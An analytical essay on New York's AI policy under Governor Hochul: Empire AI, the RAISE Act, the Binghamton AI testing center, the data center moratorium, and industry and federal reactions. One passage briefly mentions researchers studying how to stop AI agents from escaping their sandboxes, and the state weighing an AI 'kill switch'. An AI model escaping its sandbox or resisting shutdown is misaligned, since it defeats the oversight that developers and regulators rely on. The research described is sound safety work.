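# Can New York both regulate AI and profit from it? Hell Gate's question and the evidence

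## What Hell Gate wrote and what it was responding to

New York State regulates artificial intelligence and spends public money to develop it. Since January 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul has backed a supercomputer for university AI research, signed a safety law for the companies that build the most powerful models, and paused permits for the largest data centers. On 10 November 2026, she launched a research center at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY), to test advanced AI systems independently of their makers. Hell Gate, a small New York City news site, responded the next morning with a short item, *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026).

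The governor says New York can both regulate AI and profit from it, because oversight and growth support each other. Some critics think the rules are driving AI business away, while others think the state has already conceded too much to the industry.

### The policies in question

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few large companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts safety and reporting duties on these developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit the severe risks of their models. They must also register with a new state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

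Empire AI is a $500 million public-private consortium that gives university researchers a shared AI supercomputer in Buffalo. CNY Business Journal listed its seven founding members as SUNY, the City University of New York, Cornell, Columbia, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute. The new center at Binghamton, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), will use Empire AI's computing power to run its tests.

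The moratorium pauses state environmental permits for "hyperscale" (very large) data centers for up to one year. Data centers are buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models.

The main dates are these:

- January 2024: Hochul proposes Empire AI in her State of the State address, the governor's annual statement of plans. Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024) gave the total as $400 million. The state's share was $275 million, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*, and four universities were to add $25 million each.
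- Spring 2024: The state budget for fiscal 2025 establishes the consortium.
- 12 June 2025: The RAISE Act passes both houses of the Legislature.
- December 2025: Hochul signs the Act, having agreed with lawmakers to amend it substantially, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recorded.
- 13 January 2026: Hochul announces plans for DIGIT, which JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) summarized.
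- 21 January 2026: Hochul announces the Binghamton center and a $30 million gift to start it.
- 14 July 2026: Hochul orders the moratorium.
- 21 September 2026: Hochul announces DIGIT's first full-time hire.
- 10 November 2026: Hochul launches the center, and Hell Gate's item follows a day later.
- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect.

Hochul therefore announced the center twice, ten months apart. The main new elements in November were the center's leadership, its research program and the Act's approaching effective date.

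### The item of 11 November

Hell Gate's journalists own the site, and subscribers fund it. They founded it in 2022, and by October 2026 it had about 11,000 paid subscribers. On its *About Us* page, Hell Gate promises reporting that is "deeply skeptical of power but stubbornly idealistic". A Columbia Journalism Review reporter who went to one of the site's election parties found a left-leaning and fairly young crowd, and the site's writing reminded the reporter of the old alternative weeklies. Esther Wang, one of the founders, told the magazine, "We bring voice to the stories, as well as analysis."

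The item led "Morning Spew", the site's daily news roundup, and carried the byline "Hell Gate" instead of a reporter's name. The roundup is quick and joking. The 5 October edition, Hell Gate's *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026), also led with AI, and its subheading read "To save humanity as we know it. And more links for your Monday." The 11 November subheading, "The state's uneasy honeytrap dynamic, plus more news for your Wednesday", follows the same pattern and shouldn't be read as a worked-out theory of regulation.

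Four paragraphs of news follow. In the first, Hell Gate presents the center as another step in Hochul's mission to "rein in artificial intelligence" in the absence of federal regulation, and calls it the nation's first academic research center focused on AI safety. In the second, it quotes Hochul describing the center's computing power as the highest "anywhere outside the private sector".

According to the third paragraph, about 80 "elite scientists" will test AI systems. Greg Morrisett, the interim co-director, gives two examples of their work. They will look for ways to stop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run them, and they will work out how best to evaluate AI companies' safeguards. In connection with sandbox escapes, the item mentions a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers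 share AI models, and links to an earlier Hell Gate story, *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026). Its subheading included the complaint that the mayor was "not too specific about how the City can act".

The fourth paragraph covers the center's funding and the RAISE Act. The center will run on Empire AI. Its funding comes from a $30 million gift by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg who also chairs Empire AI's board, and $25 million in research investment by SUNY and the state. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, companies will have to submit their safety frameworks to the state, and the center's researchers will also assess them.

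After that paragraph, readers have to enter an email address to see the rest. The word "honeytrap" appears only in the subheading and the page's web address, and "profit" only in the headline. None of the four opening paragraphs explains either word or criticizes the center. From here on, any account of what the trap is or who might profit is interpretation.

Hell Gate's item mostly agrees with other reports of the launch on the facts. Hell Gate wrote that the center will "employ" its scientists, whereas Fingerlakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) described a statewide network whose members stay at their home institutions. Fingerlakes1.com also credited the gift to a group of donors led by Secunda. The reports differ more in framing. Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) presented the center to Engadget's readers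 as a check on AI companies' work, which is close to Hochul's line that the stakes are too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". Spangler's Newsday report, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026), kept the word "independent" in quotation marks. Hell Gate's headline questioned the state's motives rather than the companies' honesty.

### Two readings of "honeytrap"

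A honeytrap is a lure that compromises whoever takes it. The word comes from espionage, where an agent seduces a target, giving the agent's employers a hold over that person. In the phrase "the state's uneasy honeytrap dynamic", the state could be either setting the trap or falling into it.

In one reading, the state sets the trap by drawing AI companies in with skilled people, computing power and a large market of customers, then holding them to its rules. Hochul's record gives this some support. Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) called her a unique example of a governor trying to balance AI safety rules with a welcome for AI development. The trade group Tech:NYC (2026) praised DIGIT, Empire AI and the Binghamton center in a single statement and spoke of New York as "the premier destination for tech". This praise from the companies' own association suggests that the state's offer is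 attractive or that its rules are light.

Computing power is a problem for this reading because it is a less plausible attraction for the frontier companies than talent or customers. Empire AI serves universities, and Hochul's boast about it excludes the private sector because those companies have far more computing power of their own. They would benefit from Empire AI only indirectly, by hiring people who train on it.

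In the other reading, the industry's money attracts the state and compromises it. A government that counts on AI for jobs, gifts and research funds has something to lose each time it enforces a rule. Political scientists call the advanced form of this "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Two lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the RAISE Act's reach was "dampened considerably" through amendments the governor insisted on. Hell Gate's item links the Act's name to a City & State story with "watered down AI regs" in its web address, so the item's writer knew of that complaint.

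This reading has weak points. The money for Secunda's gift comes from financial data, and Bloomberg is not one of the frontier developers whose models the center will test. Hochul also gave a reason for the amendments unrelated to money, objecting in her approval message that the bill placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". It is fair to doubt that this was her whole reason, but the amendments alone do not prove capture.

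The headline perhaps leans toward the second reading, since it makes New York the one with the appetite. That is weak evidence, and both readings are guesses about what Hell Gate meant, but they lead to different expectations. If the state has set the trap, we would expect companies to stay in New York and the rules to constrain them. If the state is caught in the trap, we would expect it to weaken the rules wherever money is at stake. Both could also be true of different parts of the same policy.

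### What "profit" could mean

The sums in the item's opening paragraphs are all money going into research, not income to the state. The headline's "profit" could therefore mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

In the plainest sense, profiting from AI means jobs and tax revenue. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) names Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the companies opening new offices in the city, counts more than 2,000 startups, and credits the tech sector with much of the city's growth since the pandemic. Axios mentioned a $33 million expansion in Manhattan by ElevenLabs, a London company known for synthetic voices, and a $100 billion semiconductor plant that Micron plans to build in the state. These last two are weak evidence about regulation, because neither company is the kind of developer the RAISE Act was written for. Better evidence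 would be where frontier developers have hired and opened offices since the Act passed, and whether any of them has named the law as a reason to go elsewhere.

Research money and prestige are a second kind of profit, and the state already has a good deal of both. SUNY (2026) announced the $30 million as the largest academic gift in Binghamton's history and linked it to Hochul's goal of doubling research at SUNY. A planned expansion, Empire AI Beta, would bring the system to 11 times its former scale and, by SUNY's account, make it the most advanced academic supercomputer in the world. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) calls the center "the first center of its kind in the country", while Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* page calls it "one of the nation's first". The important issue for Hell Gate's question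 is whether the people who supply the money and the computers have any say over what the center tests and publishes.

"Profit" could also mean the property taxes and fees that data centers pay, plus whatever a host town can negotiate. This sense comes from the wider debate in the state, since the item's opening does not mention data centers. Early in 2026, lawmakers proposed a three-year pause on new data centers over electricity costs and environmental impact, as Digital Watch's *New York launches 2026 with new AI proposals* (2026) reported. Hochul's shorter moratorium delays this income, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state cannot refuse the industry's money. Judging this kind of profit requires local evidence of what towns and workers receive from a data center and what other customers then pay for power.

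The last sense of profit is political credit, which goes to officeholders regardless of what the treasury receives, and they can earn it by regulating. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that in September the governor raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch". *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a unit that Attorney General Letitia James created a week after the center's launch to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms. On 24 November Hochul signed a ban on toys containing AI chatbots and promised more, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026). In this sense the two halves of Hell Gate's headline do not conflict, because a governor can profit from AI by being seen to regulate it. The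 risk is that officeholders get the credit when they announce the rules, before anyone knows how strictly the state will enforce them. DIGIT got its first full-time employee a little over three months before the Act was due to take effect.

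## The governor's case that oversight and growth support each other

Hochul made her case most briefly in July 2026, while defending the data center moratorium. She said that New Yorkers want protection and companies want certainty, and "We'll give them both." Her remarks are from Grabien's rough transcript, *Gov. Hochul on One-Year Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers*.

Hochul made a fuller case in January 2026, when she announced the Binghamton center. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), she believes AI can bring breakthroughs in health, security and economic opportunity, but only with "safe, transparent, and trustworthy foundations". Independent research can supply those foundations. Secunda, who led the gift that started the center, added that people must trust AI before anyone can capture its benefits "at full scale".

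### The argument in steps

Hochul has made her case in pieces, at press conferences and in press releases since 2024. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. AI can bring New York jobs, companies and scientific discoveries. (Testable, though much of it lies in the future.)
2. People, businesses and public agencies hold back from using AI that they do not trust. (Testable.)
3. Safety rules and independent tests make AI more trustworthy, and people trust it more as a result. (Testable, as two separate claims.)
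4. Companies prefer clear rules to uncertainty, so moderate rules will not drive them away. (Testable.)
5. Public research and computing power attract talented people to the state, and some of them go on to start or staff companies there. (Testable.)
6. The state should want both safety and growth, and should not give up either one for the other. (A value judgment.)

If all of this holds, New York gains more from both regulating AI and investing in it than from doing either alone. Almost every step is a factual claim that evidence could disprove, which is a merit of the argument.

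Trust in AI is less closely tied to growth in New York than Hochul's statements suggest, because developers sell the same models everywhere. If researchers in Binghamton show that a model is safe, its developer may win customers in Ohio or France as easily as in New York, and the jobs that follow may go to California. New York would then be paying for tests that benefit everyone. Hochul's case for growth inside the state therefore also depends on her claim about talent, because the people who come to do the research have to stay and build something there.

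Trust matters most directly when government uses AI. Hochul said the center would give New Yorkers confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications", and an agency could immediately use independent test results to decide whether to buy an AI system. She had already told the state's technology office in January 2024 to write a policy on how agencies evaluate and adopt AI (Buffalo Rising, *Tesla planning 500 million supercomputer at Riverbend site*, 2024).

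The promise of certainty is already in some doubt. On 21 September 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, Hochul said the state was looking at ways to strengthen it. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this "a significant about-face", since she had spent the previous year getting the bill weakened. DIGIT can also propose new laws and regulations. In November Hochul said her January State of the State address would include a package of AI proposals. Clark (2026), in *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda*, summarized her message as a warning that companies hoping to avoid strict guardrails were running out of time.

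A company planning for 2027 therefore knows what the Act requires on 1 January but has little idea what it will require by December. Hochul would presumably reply that the rules have to change with the technology, which she told reporters in September was moving "at warp speed". A permanent office that companies can talk to may also be easier to plan around than a new bill every session. That is a reasonable reply, but a predictable process is less than the certainty about rules that she promised in July.

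### From winning the race to getting it right

Hochul used to talk about AI mainly as a competition. In January 2024 she told an audience in Buffalo that she wanted New York to be "the capital of AI development", and spoke of students and professors "ready to win this race" (University at Buffalo, 2024). Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence* quotes her from the same period as saying, "Whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history". StateScoop's *New York expands ‘AI for good’ research consortium* shows that in February 2025 she was still describing a race, between the United States and "China and the rest of the world".

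By July 2026 the governor's language had changed. She explained that she now supported a pause on large data centers because the aim was to be "the first to get it right".

The governor's attention to AI safety predates 2026. The state budget that created Empire AI in 2024 came with a law requiring political communications to disclose deceptive media, including altered images, video and audio. Her policy has included both growth and oversight from the start, though the emphasis has shifted between them.

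Still, Hochul's case for oversight fits with her talk of an AI race only if the race is won by building systems that hospitals, banks and governments are willing to rely on. Oversight could then be an advantage. But if the winner is whoever builds the most powerful systems first, a state that requires tests, reports and pauses falls behind, because they all take time. In 2024 Hochul spoke as though speed and dominance mattered most.

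### How Empire AI grew

Empire AI is New York's main AI purchase, so it is the best place to look for evidence of growth. It addresses the price of computing power. Training a modern AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and large technology companies own most of them. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) argued that researchers, public interest organizations and small companies were "being left behind". By pooling their money, the consortium's members could buy machines that no single university could afford.

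The first $400 million consisted of a $250 million capital grant from the state, $25 million from SUNY over ten years, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners. The private partners included Secunda and the Simons Foundation, a research charity that runs the Flatiron Institute. The founders set up the consortium as a nonprofit corporation, with the state and the universities sharing seats on its board.

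In February 2025 Hochul announced another $165 million, subject to the Legislature's approval. StateScoop reported that $90 million would come from the state budget, $25 million from SUNY and $50 million from three proposed members: Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester. All three have since joined, bringing the membership to ten. The two announcements add up to about $565 million, consistent with the state's usual description of "more than $500 million". Roughly 70 percent of the money in each round was public.

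That money pays for a system that the consortium is building in phases:

| Phase | Start | Cost or funder | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Fall 2024 | Gift from the Simons Foundation | More than 130 research projects by August 2026 |
| Beta | August 2026 | $40 million | 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models, 40 times its capacity for running them, 8 times its storage |
| Gamma | Late summer 2028 (planned) | Part of the consortium's overall funding | A permanent 46,000-square-foot building in Buffalo |

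When Beta came online, the governor's office linked it to the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a program planned by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) stated that Empire AI had "served as model" for the program. In the same release, Hochul said more cautiously that the hubs "embrace the same core principle". New York may well have influenced the program, since it was early in pooling public and private money for academic computing at this scale, but the only evidence here is the state's own claim. The release quotes state officials, legislators and university leaders, but nobody from the NSF.

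Hochul led the groundbreaking for the Gamma building on 19 November 2026, eight days after Hell Gate's item. By then the schedule seemed to have slipped. In August the governor's office had said that construction was continuing and that the facility would be complete by the end of 2027, but UBNow reported in *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) that it would be operational in late summer 2028. Installing and testing the machines could account for some of the gap. The building's waste heat will warm other parts of the campus, and outside air will provide most of its cooling. The moratorium does not block the project, because Hochul's order exempts research centers and educational facilities, as King (2026) explained in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*.

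In her speech at the site, Hochul said that the state had promised to put New York "at the forefront of the AI revolution" while making safe development a top priority, and that it was now delivering. *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026), from the public radio station BTPM, paraphrased her as saying that the state's AI initiative aims for good, not profit. That comes close to a direct answer to Hell Gate's question, though there is no sign that she had its headline in mind.

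Her answer also differs from the one she gave in 2024. At a celebration of the new budget that spring, she compared Empire AI to the Erie Canal, which made New York the country's leading port in the nineteenth century. She predicted "jobs and commercialization, new jobs, new entrepreneurs", according to New York NOW's *Hochul Says Her AI Initiative Is the State’s New “Erie Canal”*. The statements are compatible if "not profit" means only that nobody will make money from running the supercomputer, but they conflict if it means that the state isn't seeking an economic return, which was a large part of her case for the project.

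### What the state has measured

The promises about jobs were ambitious, but none of those cited here included a target number or a date. Hochul said Empire AI could create thousands of well-paid jobs and revive the upstate economy, New York NOW reported. She also predicted that it would "launch new companies and products", according to Caribbean Life. In October 2024 the governor's office added that universities would use the machines to "incubate the AI-focused technology startups of the future".

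The state's figures since then have covered research. By August 2026, Alpha had supported more than 130 projects and hundreds of researchers, and more than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta. Some of the work has obvious public value. Researchers have used the system to develop AI models that help doctors find lung cancer on CT scans, to work on speech therapy for children, and to study how hate speech spreads online. University at Buffalo researchers have applied it to drug discovery and wildfire prediction. The August release did not include figures for jobs created or companies started.

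Small companies also get less attention than they did in 2024, when they were among the groups "being left behind." All ten members are universities or research institutions, and the governor's office described Beta's users as academic researchers.

It is too early to say that the promise of jobs has been broken. Alpha was a donated starter system, Beta has been running for four months, and Gamma is nearly two years away. University research often takes a long time to become a business, and it may never do so. But the state could already be counting the companies that grow out of Empire AI projects, checking how many stay in New York, and tracking where the researchers who trained on the machines take jobs. It would also need some comparison, since Columbia and Cornell were producing startups long before Empire AI existed.

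If lawmakers approved the 2025 expansion in full, the public contribution to Empire AI is about $390 million. If the program created 2,000 jobs, each would cost the public around $195,000, not counting the value of the research. That would be expensive for a jobs program. Empire AI makes more sense as a research program that might produce some jobs, which is close to how Hochul described it in November.

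### Training programs, startups and tax breaks

The state's most recent effort to bring people into AI work is the AI Jobs Institute, a training hub in Long Island City, Queens, that Hochul announced on 22 October 2026. A nonprofit called Pursuit will design and run it. Gioino (2026) reported in *No city employs more tech workers than New York* that the city and state are putting in $10 million and that the institute aims to train up to 40,000 New Yorkers by 2032. Private funders, including Google's charitable arm, Wells Fargo and Adobe, will pay the operating costs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are supplying credits and certificates.

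The target looks optimistic. Pursuit replaced its old software curriculum with a 630-hour AI course about three years ago, and only 400 to 500 people have gone through the new program, including those who took shorter workshops. Gioino calculated that the program would have to grow roughly eighty-fold in six years to reach 40,000. The public contribution is $250 per trainee, so either private donors will have to pay most of the cost or most trainees will get something much shorter than the full course.

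The state set no targets for how many trainees should find jobs or what they should earn. Pursuit says its programs have produced more than $1 billion in lifetime wage gains, but it was founded in 2012, so many of those gains presumably belong to people who trained for software jobs in a better market. Gioino also cited Census Bureau research showing that graduates in computer science and other fields exposed to AI have been finding fewer jobs and earning less since ChatGPT came out. If there are fewer entry-level jobs, a training program may only change who gets them.

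Hochul can point to growth in the region's tech workforce. The New York metropolitan area had 394,300 tech workers in 2025, passing the San Francisco Bay Area for the first time in the 13 years of an annual count by the property firm CBRE. Much of the increase came from banks and other financial firms hiring people with AI skills. The RAISE Act does not regulate firms that only use AI, so the increase is weak evidence on whether oversight helps or hurts growth. A large part of New York's AI economy appears to fall outside the law.

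Other programs are smaller:

- AI Prep for Jobs, which Pursuit also leads, will put 420 low-income New Yorkers through accelerated courses.
- Stony Brook University will give 40 undergraduates from two other campuses an eight-week research placement and a $5,000 stipend each, $200,000 in all, as SUNY (2026) announced.
- The University at Buffalo will work with 11 other campuses and choose 25 fellows to redesign courses around AI.
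- Binghamton will offer a free online course in the basics of AI with six partner colleges.
- SUNY will set up a research center called INSPIRE and new Departments of AI and Society on some campuses, according to Stony Brook University's *Governor Hochul Announces Steps to Advance Artificial Intelligence Capability at SUNY*.

Hochul also created a commission, FutureWorks, to study how AI affects workers. It is due to deliver proposals on training, job quality and the social safety net by the end of 2026.

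Direct help for AI companies is much harder to find. In 2025 Hochul's office said she had launched initiatives to "increase capital access for AI startups", but the announcement gave no amount. In January 2024 she announced that Tesla would install a $500 million supercomputer at its Buffalo factory to process data from its cars. That was planned private spending, and such announcements are poor evidence of what companies go on to build. She has moved the other way on taxes, saying in July that she wanted to repeal the sales tax exemptions for massive data centers. Apart from the help for startups, the state's money is going to universities, students and trainees.

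This weakens one version of Hell Gate's honeytrap, in which New York pays AI companies to come and then regulates them. It fits the governor's theory fairly well, since she expects talent and trust to attract the companies. It also means her theory depends on indirect effects, which take longer to appear and are harder to trace to any one policy.

### The trade group's version

Hochul's claim that companies like clear rules would be more convincing if companies made it themselves. The trade group Tech:NYC said something close to it in January 2026, when it called DIGIT, then only a proposed office, a "clear, consistent framework that both businesses and New Yorkers need". In the same statement, it cited Empire AI and the Binghamton center as proof that the state was "proactively building" the future.

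Tech:NYC had criticized a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, more than a year earlier. The bill would have made large AI developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and would have required a kill switch to shut down dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Tech:NYC's *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure* argued that the bill was too vague, particularly where it barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk". The group also thought the bill would discourage developers from making their models public, which would hurt startups that build on them. It repeated Newsom's complaint that the bill singled out the largest companies instead of the riskiest uses.

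Tech:NYC concluded that New York lawmakers should match the rules to the risk, so that a chatbot handling returns for a clothing store faces fewer duties than a system recommending medical treatment. It also said they should define their terms precisely and write the law with the industry. The group added that "Tech:NYC and our members support AI regulation." It did not name those members in the post. It would help to know who they are, because a startup that the RAISE Act does not cover has different interests from a developer that must register under it.

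The final version of the RAISE Act met several of Tech:NYC's objections. As Edwards explained, the original bill banned companies from releasing unsafe models, while the amended one requires only a warning in their safety plans. Hochul's stated reason for demanding changes was a lack of specificity, which was also one of Tech:NYC's main complaints about SB 1047. Vagueness is a common objection to new laws, though, so this doesn't show that the group persuaded her. The Act still applies only to large developers, as SB 1047 would have, but Tech:NYC welcomed it anyway. The group's support seems to have depended more on how demanding the requirements were than on which companies had to meet them.

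On the day Hochul signed the Act, Tech:NYC (2025) said it approved because aligning the law largely with California's would reduce "patchwork policy" and set clearer expectations for companies that work in several states. This is good evidence that the industry prefers one set of rules to two. It is weaker evidence for Hochul's larger claim that oversight and growth support each other, because the group was not choosing between regulation and none. Companies that already had to comply with California's law gave up little by accepting a similar one in New York.

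Tech:NYC called SB 1047's kill switch "extremely burdensome" and said it showed how poorly regulators understood the technology. Hochul has now raised the same idea for New York. If she includes it in her January proposals, Tech:NYC's response would be a much better test of whether companies value New York's oversight or simply find it easy to comply with.

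## The case that New York is driving AI business away

Hochul's Republican opponents think companies will go elsewhere instead of waiting for New York's rules. Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive who ran against her for governor in 2026, accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses". In their debate he faulted her for "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and asked why she hadn't brought everyone involved together to work out a policy first. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* that Blakeman accepts that data centers raise real problems with water and energy supply. But he complains that she had four years to prepare for them and then imposed a ban because she needed more time.

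Hochul replied that she was "trying to have a smart policy" and said, "We are pro-technology, pro-innovation." This did not answer his point about timing. She had shared some of his worry in May, two months before she ordered the pause, when she told reporters that she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium" because she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry.

President Trump attacked Hochul's data center moratorium the day after she signed it. He called it a "terrible decision" and described the taxes and jobs from data centers as "LIQUID GOLD" that would now flow to "Red States, and some Blue", according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). He named Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona as states courting the companies. He also wrote that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built", according to Reisman's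 *Trump knocks Hochul's data center moratorium* (2026). That was wrong, since her order covers only the largest projects and exempts those that already have construction permits.

Trump added that Democrats must not cause the country to lose data centers and AI to China (quoted in Combs, 2026, *Trump criticises New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). This is a separate claim and harder to support, because a data center that moves from New York to Texas is still in the United States.

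Hochul answered that she did not consider giving companies taxpayer money "without conditions" to be liquid gold. Once the state has told companies what it expects, she said, "they'll come back to New York on our terms," which implies that some may leave for a while.

In these remarks, Blakeman and Trump were talking about data centers. The RAISE Act has different critics, mostly trade groups, investors and members of Congress. Companies could avoid building data centers in New York and still hire there, or accept the moratorium but object to the RAISE Act, so evidence about one policy is of little use in judging the other.

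### How rules might push companies out

Critics argue that four things drive AI business away from New York: the cost of complying, uncertainty about future rules, the signal a ban sends, and competition from other states. Each would leave different evidence.

While the RAISE Act was still a bill, opponents objected mainly to the cost of compliance. The National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) explains their warning that the bill could make AI companies leave New York or withhold their products from New Yorkers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, likened the bill to "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups. Critics expected the threat of liability for large developers to hurt startups that build on their models. Tech:NYC had made a similar argument against California's SB 1047.

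Leaving New York would not do much to help a developer avoid regulation. The 2025 bill covered models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state". Under wording like that, a company that moved its office to New Jersey would still have to comply as long as New Yorkers used its models. If compliance is a heavy burden, companies are therefore more likely to delay or withhold products in New York than to close their offices there. If frontier models keep reaching New Yorkers at the same time as everyone else after 1 January 2027, the burden is probably too small to change what companies do.

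A company can avoid New York's costs by building its data centers in another state. Ed Ra, the Republican leader in the Assembly, said New York's "hyper-regulatory process" already causes delays and adds costs, which makes the state less competitive (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

Uncertainty differs from cost because a company can budget for an expensive rule but not for an unknown one. State agencies are still writing the rules that will follow the moratorium, and the Legislature has passed its own, stricter pause, which Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto. If uncertainty is the problem, companies should hold back for now and return once the rules are public, as Hochul predicts. If they still stay away, either the rules are too costly or something else is keeping them out.

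Even a temporary moratorium costs some people money, whether or not the technology companies eventually come back. Marc Herbst of the Long Island Contractors' Association told WSHU that it means "real work disappears" for the crews who would build the roads and power lines. The head of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union also called the moratorium a job-killer.

One argument against the moratorium is that it will deter even companies it doesn't cover. Stacey Sikes, acting head of the Long Island Association, a business group, said the pause sends the wrong signal and that "investment and innovation will locate elsewhere". If she is right, AI offices, hiring and startup funding should grow more slowly in New York than in comparable states, even among firms with no plans for a data center. This prediction is the hardest to test because many other things affect investment.

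Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had an early reaction that does not fit well with the claim that New York is driving AI business away. It told Campbell that Hochul had taken "a pretty moderate position". But the group was comparing her order with the Legislature's bill, so its praise may only mean that it preferred the milder of two pauses.

Trump's main argument, and the easiest to check, is that New York will lose business to other states. AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), an opinion piece on a New York technology site, argues that the computing capacity New York refuses will go to Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas, because "capital flows where it's welcomed." NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that other states had protected people from rising energy costs without halting investment.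 About 30 large projects were pending in New York when Hochul acted. If the competition argument is right, many of their developers should build equivalent projects in other states.

That prediction depends on other states staying welcoming, and two of the four Trump named have become less so. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced his own data center moratorium in August. Texas agencies must audit proposed projects' power use, water use and tax breaks, and Abbott said projects that fail should not be connected to the grid (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Arizona has paused new sales tax exemptions for data centers for three years (Fortune, 2026). By late October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium.

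However, the bans under consideration may not pass, and most Texas projects may survive the audit. Some places clearly still want the kind of project New York has paused. Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to a separate Fortune report (2026).

### The patchwork argument and the federal order

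The general objection to state AI laws is that fifty legislatures could write fifty sets of rules for the same product. A developer with customers across the country would have to follow all of them and keep up with changes. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count cited by S&P Global.

That total exaggerates the burden on any one company. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by mid-2026 state lawmakers had retreated from broad AI bills and were passing narrower ones. Many covered particular uses, such as chatbots that talk to children or software that employers use. Some of these may barely apply to a developer of frontier models. New York also reduced the patchwork problem by largely aligning the RAISE Act with California's law.

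The argument that conflicting state laws slow AI companies down supports a national standard better than it supports the claim that New York is losing business. Any such slowdown would affect companies wherever they have their offices, so New York has no more to lose than a state with no AI law.

Trump put the patchwork argument at the center of Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that the patchwork is hardest on startups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. He wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave federal officials several jobs in the meantime:

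- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the money in a $42.45 billion federal broadband program.
- Other agencies had to consider whether to make grants conditional on states not passing or not enforcing such laws.
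- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers had to draft legislation for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

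The communications commission's task matters most for the RAISE Act, which is largely a reporting and disclosure law. Trump also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. Although he has attacked New York's moratorium, his order mostly left data center infrastructure to the states.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Lawyers at Baker Botts noted that the task force did not change any company's obligations. The Justice Department would still have to challenge a law in court.

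Two Republican members of Congress, Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, tried to get New York onto the Commerce Department's list. In February, they wrote to the commerce secretary that the RAISE Act would make the state a "de facto national regulator" (Evans, 2026). They complained of annual audits and broad liability, but their letter is a poor guide to what the final law requires because it cited the 2025 bill, which Hochul and lawmakers had since agreed to amend.

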